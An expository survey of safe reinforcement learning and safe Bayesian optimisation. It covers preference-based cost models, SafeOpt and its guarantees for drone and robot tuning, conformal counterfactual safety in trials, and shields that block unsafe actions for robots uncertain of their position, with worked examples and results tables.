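A designer can ask which of two trajectories is safer instead of whether a single trajectory is safe. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) combine such comparisons with safe/unsafe labels in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. They find that the usual logistic model of comparisons underestimates rare, severe harm.

Suppose nine episodes have a safety cost of 10 each and the tenth has a cost of 150. The average is 24, above a limit of 20. A model that gives the tenth episode a cost of 50 still ranks all ten correctly, but its average is 14, so the agent appears to be within the limit. Such high costs are common because one failure often leads to others, for example when a robot hits an obstacle and stays in danger.

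The remedy trains the model to give unsafe trajectories an estimated cost above the threshold plus a margin δ, instead of just above the threshold as in the standard model. This raises the estimates for unsafe episodes, and therefore the average. During training, the program adjusts δ so that the share of trajectories it predicts to be unsafe matches the share labeled unsafe.

The table gives the true average cost after training on three tasks in which a robot has to reach a target, push a box or press a button without hitting obstacles.

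| Task | Limit | Agent given the true cost | Comparisons with a margin | Standard comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 20 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.0 |
| Push a box | 35 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 41.9 |
| Press a button | 40 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 50.8 |

The margin brought the cost below the limit in every case. Reward barely fell in two tasks, but for pushing the box it was 3.2, compared with 4.8 for the agent that received the true cost. Too large a margin made the robot overcautious.

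On the button task, the standard model predicted safety slightly more accurately than the model with the margin (82% versus 80%), yet the policy trained with it exceeded the limit by about a quarter. High accuracy in a safety model, including the 97–99% for the walking robot, therefore doesn't establish that a policy trained with it will be safe. The policy's safety depends on how large the model's errors are and whether they fall on the worst episodes.

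Li and colleagues used up to 20,000 simulated queries per task and assumed the answers contained no mistakes. This assumption may contribute to the problem they solve, since in RLHF a rater's occasional mistakes reveal how large the differences are. The learned cost depends only on the current state and action, so the method could not represent the walker's 50-step limit without extra memory.

People's preferences also mix safety with other goals. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that earlier methods need either separate labels for safety and task performance or prior knowledge of the task reward. It studies the harder case in which each preference reflects an unknown mixture of goals.

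### Unsafe examples without a real accident

All these methods need examples of unsafe behaviour. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), a person produces them in a simulator. The simulator is a network that has learned from recordings of real driving how the car and track respond. The person drives in it for a few minutes and can leave the road without damaging anything. They then compare short clips and give a reason for each choice.

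The person's reason for preferring a clip changes the training label. If they prefer it because it makes better progress, the label might be 0.75, so the reward model is trained to predict a 75% chance of that choice, which in the logistic model corresponds to a difference in return of about 1.1. If they prefer it because the other clip is unsafe, the label is 1, and training pushes the difference as high as it can. In tests with real users on a simulated racing track, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that using such reasons could significantly improve safety, sometimes at the expense of performance or another aspect of safety.

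This avoids accidents while people provide feedback, but the car still depends on the simulator once it is on the road. It uses the simulator to predict the results of possible actions and picks the sequence with the highest predicted reward. If the recordings contain few skids, the simulator may predict that a fast turn is harmless, and the person comparing the clips never sees the skid they would have marked as unsafe.

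## A controller tuned with noisy safety measurements

A quadrotor drone steers by a formula with a few adjustable numbers, called gains. An engineer who wants better gains has to try them in flight, and a bad choice can crash the drone. Every test flight must therefore be safe, including the first, whereas the walking robot's safety model came from recordings that included many unsafe walks. The only evidence of the drone's safety is a noisy measurement from each flight.

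*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a method for such problems. It is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the best setting of a system that is expensive to test by fitting a statistical model to a small number of trials.

### How the search expands

The designer supplies a safety limit h, at least one setting that they know to be safe, and a constant L, the most that safety can change when the setting changes by one unit. SafeOpt then repeats four steps:

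1. It fits a Gaussian process to the measurements so far. This is a probability distribution over smooth functions, so a measurement at one setting also narrows the estimate for nearby settings. For each setting x it gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x).
2. It computes a lower bound l(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and an upper bound u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x). A larger β makes the bounds more cautious.
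3. It adds a new setting x′ to the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies l(x) − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h.
4. Within the safe set, it picks out the settings that might be the best and those that might help the set grow. It tries whichever of these has the widest bounds.

Suppose the safety readings at one setting average 5.0 over 25 trials, safety must stay at or above 4, and it changes by at most 2 per unit change in the setting. If a single reading has a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2. Subtracting two standard errors gives a lower bound of 4.6. Safety at a setting 0.3 units away could then be as low as 4.6 − 0.6 = 4.0, so the search may move up to 0.3 units.

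With a standard deviation of 3, the standard error is 0.6 and the lower bound is 3.8, which is too low to certify even the setting where the readings were taken. If this was the starting point, SafeOpt still treats it as safe because the designer declared it so, but the search cannot move beyond it. Raising the bound back to 4.6 would take 225 trials. Even perfect measurements would allow a move of only 0.5 units.

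The search also can't cross an unsafe gap to reach a better region. Sui and colleagues therefore promise only that SafeOpt finds a nearly optimal setting among those it can safely reach. One of their tests used recordings of 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, for which a poor electrode configuration can be painful. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser soon chose configurations below the safety limit, while SafeOpt very rarely did.

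### Thirty flights

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) were the first to apply the method to a real robot, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. They tuned two gains, which had 10,000 possible combinations. In each trial, the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways, and its score depended on how quickly and smoothly it did so. A setting counted as safe if it did not perform much worse than the initial one, which was stable but performed poorly.

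They set β to 2 and dropped L, relying on the Gaussian process alone to judge untested settings. The score was noisy, mostly because the drone didn't always start from exactly the same position, and they assumed the noise had a standard deviation equal to 10% of the initial controller's score. After 30 flights the program had found gains that gave a smooth, fast response. It had tried no setting below the safety threshold, even though the range deliberately included gains certain to cause a crash. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have started with an unstable controller.

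A controller can follow its path closely on average and still overshoot dangerously, so the performance score is a poor measure of safety. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) therefore measured each safety requirement separately, using quantities such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during a flight. For a controller setting to count as safe, every measurement must stay within its limit.

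### What the guarantee assumes

SafeOpt's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm tries only safe settings. The original proof assumes that the noise averages zero regardless of what happened earlier and never exceeds a fixed size. Later versions allow sub-Gaussian noise, whose extreme values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with a known scale R.

As with rewards, more trials don't remove a bias. If the sensor reads 1.2 too high on every flight, measurements of a setting with a true safety value of 3.8 still average 5.0, and further trials only increase the program's confidence that the setting is safe.

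The theorem also requires much wider bounds than the ones in the worked example. The original formula is

β² = 2B + 300γ · ln³(t/δ)

where t is the trial number, γ measures how much the trials can reveal about the function, and B limits how large and how uneven the function can be. With γ = 1 and a 5% failure probability, β is at least 90 on the first trial. Bounds that wide would stop almost any search, so engineers have usually set β to 2, 3 or 4.

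According to the 2016 paper, a constant β roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, so those values give no guarantee for the whole search. A normally distributed estimate falls more than two standard errors above the truth 2.3% of the time, so in 30 independent checks there is a 50% chance that at least one lower bound is too high. Such an error leads to an unsafe trial only if the setting is close enough to the limit.

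In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one simulated function, with β = 2 and well-behaved, normally distributed noise. In 2,862 of those runs, SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting. The drone's 30 safe flights are therefore encouraging but weak evidence that β = 2 is safe in general.

Tighter formulas for β now exist, and Fiedler and colleagues built them into a version of SafeOpt that keeps the guarantee. The formulas still depend on B, which an engineer can rarely derive from knowledge of the machine. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that algorithms relying on such a number cannot currently ensure safety in practice. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates B from data and proves safety for the resulting algorithm.

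Fiedler and colleagues' alternative bases safety on L, which is easier to interpret because it is a maximum rate of change, but the designer still has to set it correctly. If safety in the worked example can change by 4 per unit instead of 2, a move of 0.3 units could lower safety from 4.6 to 3.4. Estimating L from trials doesn't solve this, because those trials would already have to be safe.

### Noise that grows with the action

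Measurements often become less reliable as a machine is pushed harder. Suppose the noise is 1 near the starting setting and 3 further out, but the program assumes it is 1 everywhere. If 25 trials at an outer setting average 5.0, the program computes a lower bound of 4.6 when the correct one is 3.8. It then approves a further move that the data don't support.

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (December 2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, tested a harder case. The noise grew in proportion to the size of the action and followed a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom. This distribution has heavier tails than a standard normal distribution and produces values beyond ±4 about 40 times as often. The standard method's bounds were too narrow, so it tried unsafe settings.

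However, the comparison used a noise scale of R = 0.00001 for the standard method. At an action of 1, the true noise has a standard deviation of about 0.22, more than 20,000 times larger. No value of R would have been strictly valid, because Student-t noise isn't sub-Gaussian, but the comparison mainly shows the danger of badly underestimating the noise and doesn't isolate the effect of heavy tails.

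The alternative replaces the formula for R with simulation. Before each trial, the program draws many samples ("scenarios") from a model of the noise and uses the largest absolute value as a bound on the real error. For 99.9% confidence that each bound has at most a 10% chance of being too small, a search with one function to measure needs 71 samples for the first trial and 171 for the 200th. If the noise model is right, the samples account for heavy tails and for noise that depends on the action. With these bounds, the search was more cautious and stayed safe.

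In exchange for this generality, the method loses most of the benefit of averaging. Its bound allows for all the errors being in the same direction, so repeating a measurement barely shrinks the part of the bound that comes from noise. In the worked example with normal noise of 1, the largest of about 100 samples would typically be 2.7. The lower bound would then be about 2.3, far below the limit, even after 25 trials. Tokmak and colleagues found their method comparable to the standard one under well-behaved noise, but that noise never exceeded 0.001.

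They also tuned a controller for a Franka robot arm in simulation for 200 trials without a violation. That test used small, normally distributed noise of constant size, so it doesn't show how the method handles heavy-tailed noise on a robot. The designer also needs a noise model to sample from, and the samples won't include any occasional sensor failures that the model omits.

### Safe places with no way back

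SafeOpt can jump from one safe setting to any other, but a Mars rover has to drive between locations. A flat crater floor may be safe to stand on but still trap the rover if the crater's walls are too steep to climb.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, extend the approach to constrained decision processes in which every visited state must be safe. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, keeps two sets of states. The pessimistic set contains states whose safety follows from the lower bounds and that the agent can reach from the safe set and leave by a safe route. The optimistic set contains states that might still be safe, based on the upper bounds. The agent travels only within the pessimistic set while looking for places where more data could add states from the optimistic set. Once its uncertainty is low enough, it stops exploring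 and maximises reward within the safe area.

The algorithm averages readings from nearby states instead of using a Gaussian process. Each update takes a constant amount of computation, whereas the computation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings. However, averaging introduces an error that more data can't remove. If the average includes states up to a distance λ away, the bound always contains a term Lλ, because safety may differ by that much between states that far apart.

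In a test on a 40 × 40 map of real Martian terrain, slopes steeper than 29° counted as unsafe. CoLSafe-MDP explored the map in 0.79 seconds without a violation, while a Gaussian-process method took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. One violation is too small a difference to show that the new method is safer. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified safe states, compared with 674 for the Gaussian-process method, but the map has only 1,600 cells, so the larger figure can't be a count of different cells. Their proof assumes sub-Gaussian noise, a known L and exact knowledge of which cell the rover is in and where each action leads.

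### Safety compared with a treatment nobody gave

Sometimes nobody can measure safety at all. For example, a trial of a new blood pressure drug might require that no patient does much worse than they would have on the standard drug. Doctors can measure a patient's result on the new drug, but not the counterfactual result that the same patient would have had on the standard drug.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) estimates a patient's missing result under standard care using data from earlier patients who received it. The method trains a predictor on some of these patients and uses the rest to measure how far its predictions fall short. Suppose it predicts that standard care would lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 points, and 99% of the remaining patients improved by at most 6 points more than predicted. The upper estimate for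 standard care is then 10 + 6 = 16 points. If the new drug lowers the patient's blood pressure by 14 points and the trial allows a shortfall of 3, the result counts as safe because 14 − 16 + 3 = 1 is not negative.

This technique, called conformal prediction, works even when the errors aren't normally distributed. But the earlier patients must be comparable to the new ones, or their data must be correctly reweighted to account for differences, such as the new hospital treating older people.

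The search itself builds on *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023), which controls the share of unsafe trials without relying on B. It widens its bounds when violations exceed a target rate and narrows them when there are few. Because the estimate of standard care can be wrong, Avery and colleagues lower this target. If α is the permitted rate and ε is the chance that the estimate is too low, the new target is

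α′ = (α − ε)/(1 − ε)

With α = 5% and ε = 1%, the target falls to about 4%. With four such estimates, it falls to about 1%.

In tests with a chemical reaction simulator and a set of film ratings, violations stayed below the permitted rate. Most of the apparent violations were not real, because the upper estimate usually exceeded the true counterfactual. When the tolerance was small, the program often used standard care, which is safe but gives it no information about new treatments. A 5% limit counts a mild headache and a death as one violation each, and Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most medical uses.

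### The case for optimistic bounds

The methods that require a high lower bound can miss good settings, and with many parameters they may not explore at all. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) tested SafeOpt on simulated functions with 1,000 parameters, and it couldn't expand beyond its starting points.

The method, HDSafeBO, allows a setting if its upper bound is above the limit, so it can jump between separate safe regions. To limit the risk, it searches near the best safe setting found so far and shrinks that area after repeated failures. On the 1,000-parameter functions, it found better settings than five rival methods, and 19% of its trials were unsafe, compared with 22–23% for the others.

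Noise affects the two approaches in opposite ways. If the readings at a setting average 3.5 over 25 trials, below the lower limit of 4, noise of 1 gives an upper bound of 3.9 and both approaches reject the setting. With noise of 3, the upper bound is 4.7, so the optimistic approach accepts a setting that is probably unsafe. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this in their theory, which permits an upper bound only if the designer requires less than a 50% chance of safety in each trial. For stricter requirements, their formula uses a lower bound.

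The best argument for optimism is Wei and colleagues' trial with a paraplegic patient with electrodes implanted in the spinal cord. Over a month, they tested 504 stimulation settings, and control improved for seven of the eight target muscles. Three settings were rated unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but none caused pain or injury. This unsafe rate of 0.6% was far below the one in five in simulation, probably because clinical knowledge had already narrowed the range of settings. The researchers warn that the method could make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem.

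## A robot that blocks unsafe actions without knowing where it is

The engineer tuning the drone had to estimate from noisy flights which settings were safe. Sometimes the designer already knows what is dangerous, but the robot doesn't know where it is. Suppose a corridor has five cells, with a charging dock in cell 1 and an open stairwell in cell 5. The robot starts in cell 3 or cell 4 and can't tell which. Moving right is safe from cell 3, but from cell 4 the robot would fall down the stairwell.

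A penalty for falling would teach the robot to avoid the stairwell only after it had fallen, probably several times. A shield instead filters out unsafe actions before the robot chooses one. The robot can't choose a blocked move, however large or faulty the reward for moving right, but it can still exploit a faulty reward using the moves that remain.

### Tracking where the robot could be

The shield relies on the belief support, which is the set of states the robot could be in. These are the states to which its belief gives a probability above zero. After action a and observation z, the support B becomes

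B′ = all states s′ that a can lead to from some state in B, and in which the robot could observe z

This update needs a map of which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are.

Suppose cell 4 has a yellow stripe on the floor, which the robot can see only if it stops to look. From the support {3, 4}, its three actions have these results:

- Moving right leads to {4, 5}, which includes the stairwell.
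- Moving left leads to {2, 3}.
- Looking leads to {4} if the robot sees a stripe and to {3} if it doesn't.

A policy is winning if it reaches the goal with probability 1 and harm with probability 0. A support is winning if some policy wins from it, and a set of such supports is a winning region. Here {3, 4} is winning, because the robot can drive left until it reaches the dock, but {4, 5} is not. The shield allows an action only if every support that could follow is in the winning region, so it blocks moving right from {3, 4}. If the robot looks and sees no stripe, the support shrinks to {3}. The shield then allows the move, because it leads to cell 4, where the robot can still turn back.

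Including a goal keeps the robot out of dead ends, such as a ramp too steep to climb back up. It doesn't force the robot to make progress, so the robot could stand in the corridor and look at the floor forever. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) states that a shielded robot eventually reaches the goal if it keeps trying every allowed action, but there is no limit on how long this takes.

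### Why the probabilities don't matter

Carr and colleagues' shield rests on a theorem that whether a belief is winning depends only on its support. The reason is simple. Suppose a policy leads to harm with probability h(s) when the robot starts in state s. If the belief gives that state a probability b(s), the overall probability of harm is

sum over s of b(s) · h(s)

No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if h(s) is zero for every state in the support. Likewise, the average chance of reaching the goal is 1 only if the chance is 1 from every state in the support. A policy that wins from one belief therefore wins from every belief with the same support. The robot blocks the move to the right whether its chance of being in cell 4 is 50% or one in a billion.

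The theorem comes from earlier work on verification. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) turned it into a practical method. There are infinitely many beliefs but only finitely many supports, so a program can in principle check every support. But there can be far too many, since even 37 states have about 137 billion non-empty subsets. The paper's program instead works backwards from the goal. It uses a logic solver to find supports from which a simple policy wins, then treats those supports as additional goals. Any subset of a winning support is also winning, so the program needs to store only the largest ones. It can miss some winning supports, which makes the shield stricter than necessary but still safe.

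### Violations and learning speed

Carr and colleagues tested shields with five learning algorithms in six grid environments of 37 to 5,976 states. Computing each shield took less than three minutes. The table shows how many of 5,000 episodes broke the safety rule with REINFORCE, averaged over the six environments.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
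| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The researchers phased out the shield by gradually lowering the probability of applying it from 1 to 0. This worked far better than removing it suddenly, but the agent was no longer guaranteed to be safe.

In a maze with hidden traps, an unshielded deep Q-learning agent valued going south at 784 and west at 733, although going south risked a trap from some of its possible positions. It went south twice and hit a trap. Like the memoryless learner in press-or-wait, it chose the action that was better on average. In the same maze, Carr and colleagues gave another unshielded agent its belief support (the set of positions it could be in) and the shield's list of safe actions, which it was free to ignore. This agent still did much worse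 than a shielded agent that received only the raw observations.

The shield also sped up learning by giving the agent early successes to learn from, which mattered because most of the reward came at the end of a successful episode. An unshielded agent acting at random in the maze crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the exit after about 47. In another environment, where each step had a penalty of 1 and patrolling robots could catch the agent, an unshielded agent learned to stay in a safe corner. Its return was −100, compared with a best possible 991.

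The shield's benefit varied. In a task about escaping from a faster robot, random play reached the exit in 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one, and the shield barely improved the trained agent. Most of the moves it blocked carried only a small risk. Two deep versions of Q-learning struggled to find the best policy even with a shield. A shield can also lower reward. A rover with limited fuel could often reach its destination within 13 steps by risking an empty tank, but the shield made it turn back to recharge. The unshielded rover did better when episodes were very short.

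Shields also work with agents that plan while they act. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) added shields to a standard planner that could not completely avoid unsafe states by itself. It found that the shields guaranteed safety and that search time stayed similar.

### Splitting a large map into parts

The time needed to compute a shield grows quickly with the size of the map. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) therefore divides the map into parts and computes a separate shield for each. Each part includes the states just beyond its border, so its shield can block a dangerous exit. If a part doesn't contain the goal, its exits towards the goal serve as goals.

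The robot may take an action only if every shield allows it. In the corridor, one shield could cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 and 5. When the robot might be in cell 3 or 4, the first shield allows a move to the right but the second blocks it, so the robot can't move right.

The table gives the computing time in seconds, with a limit of 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours).

| Environment | States | One shield | Separate shields |
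|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 | 2 |
| Maze, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 | 1,504 |
| Maze, 20 × 20 | 401 | Timed out | 1,605 |
| Escape from a robot, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 | 213 |
| Intercept a robot, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Timed out | 4,601 |

The largest environment with a stated size in the paper has about five times as many states as the largest one that a single shield could handle. This is a smaller gain than the paper claims, which is that the method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than before.

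Agents with separate shields had no violations either, but they learned more slowly in small environments. They succeeded in 75% of training runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield, although both reached 95% after training. The researchers also had to divide the grids by hand, mostly into quadrants. The comparison with unshielded agents is less informative because its violation counts are exactly the same as those in the 2022 paper, even though the new study used four environments instead of six.

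### When the map is wrong

The guarantee of zero violations holds in the real corridor only if the map is right. For example, the floor might sometimes be wet, so that a move to the right can slide the robot two cells. If the map omits this, the shield lets the robot move right from cell 3, and the robot can fall down the stairs.

An extra transition in the map that never happens in reality is less serious. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield that only has to avoid harm remains valid with such a map, though it may block more actions than it needs to. A shield that must also guarantee reaching the goal needs an exact map. If the map wrongly lists a jammed door as one that sometimes opens, the shield may let the robot wait there forever, because a door with any positive probability of opening would eventually open if the map were correct.

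*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles uncertain transition probabilities by requiring that the agent always have a way to continue safely, whichever probabilities within a given range are correct. The designer must still specify a range that includes the true probabilities.

### When every reading is possible everywhere

Even with a correct map, the shield can be too restrictive to be useful. Suppose the robot's camera correctly reports whether a stripe is present 99% of the time in both cells. If the robot starts with even odds and looks once without seeing a stripe, the chance that it is in cell 4 falls to 1%. After three such readings with independent errors, the chance is about one in a million. But the shield still blocks the move to the right, because cell 4 can produce those readings and so the support stays at {3, 4}.

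This robot can at least drive left to the dock. If moving left from cell 3 were fatal, the shield would have to block both moves, however many readings the robot took.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) tested Carr and colleagues' shield with noisy perception. One task simulated an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. Because of the camera's errors, every support contained positions that needed conflicting corrections, so the winning region was empty. Between 91% and 96.5% of runs got stuck, meaning the shield allowed no action. In a maze with 50 states and only three possible observations, 98% to 99% got stuck. The shield worked well for balancing a pole on a cart, where one observation almost identifies the state. In that task, 98.5% of runs finished safely and none got stuck.

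The remaining runs in these tests failed despite the shield's guarantee, possibly because the researchers computed the shield from estimated error rates, and the test runs could include misreadings that were absent from the data.

### Accepting a small chance of harm

Scarbro and Mangal's alternative uses the probability of each possible state, which a support leaves out. It starts with a shield for a robot that knows its state, then allows an action if the probability that this shield would permit the action is at least β. With β = 0.95, the corridor robot could move right once a single reading has shown no stripe.

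This requires accurate error rates, which designers usually estimate from limited data. The more cautious version therefore uses a range for each rate and tests the action against the worst belief consistent with those ranges. In the paper's worked example, applied to the corridor, the robot's initial belief in cell 3 is between 40% and 60%. It gets a "no stripe" reading with probability 0.7 to 0.9 in cell 3 and 0.2 to 0.4 in cell 4. After one such reading, the lowest possible belief in cell 3 is

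0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%

and the highest is 87%. The shield uses the lower figure, so it allows the move if β is 0.5 and blocks it if β is 0.6.

The table shows results for 200 runs per shield, with each shield at the setting that gave it the fewest failures. In each run, the researchers drew the camera's true error rates at random from the estimated ranges.

| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Stuck | Safe | Maze: failed | Stuck | Safe |
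|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief support only | 9% | 91% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst-case belief | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |

Probabilities made the shields usable, but a quarter of taxiing runs still failed with the best shield. The worst-case calculation was also too slow for the two larger tasks.

The formal guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows. If the shield for known states never permits a dangerous action, the chance of staying safe for H steps is at least βᴴ. With β = 0.95 and 20 steps, this lower bound is only 36%. Guaranteeing 99% over 20 steps would require a β of about 0.9995, and the robot would then get stuck more often.

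*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, the technique from the blood pressure example, to produce a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. The set resembles a belief support without its least likely states, but it is based only on the current observation. Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield on a simulated version of the taxiing task. At 99.5% confidence, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck. At 95% confidence, none got stuck, but 75% failed.

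A designer can also limit the average harm instead of the risk of each action. In *PROSH*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) give the agent a risk budget for each episode. As in press-or-wait without the lamp, the best policy may then sometimes take a risky action that a classic shield would always block. However, the method assumes that the agent sees the full state, and its guarantee depends on how accurately a trained network predicts harm. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that lets the user set the probability threshold and replace chance events with worst-case ones.

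The better approach depends partly on what happens when the robot stops. Scarbro and colleagues suggest handing control to a person when the system gets stuck, which is reasonable for an aircraft on a taxiway but not for one in the air. The choice also depends on how far the designer trusts the probabilities. If dirt on the lens hides the stripe every time, a shield that treats three readings without a stripe as independent would calculate a one-in-a-million risk and let the robot drive into the stairwell. The support-based shield would still block the move, provided its map includes the possibility of missing the stripe.
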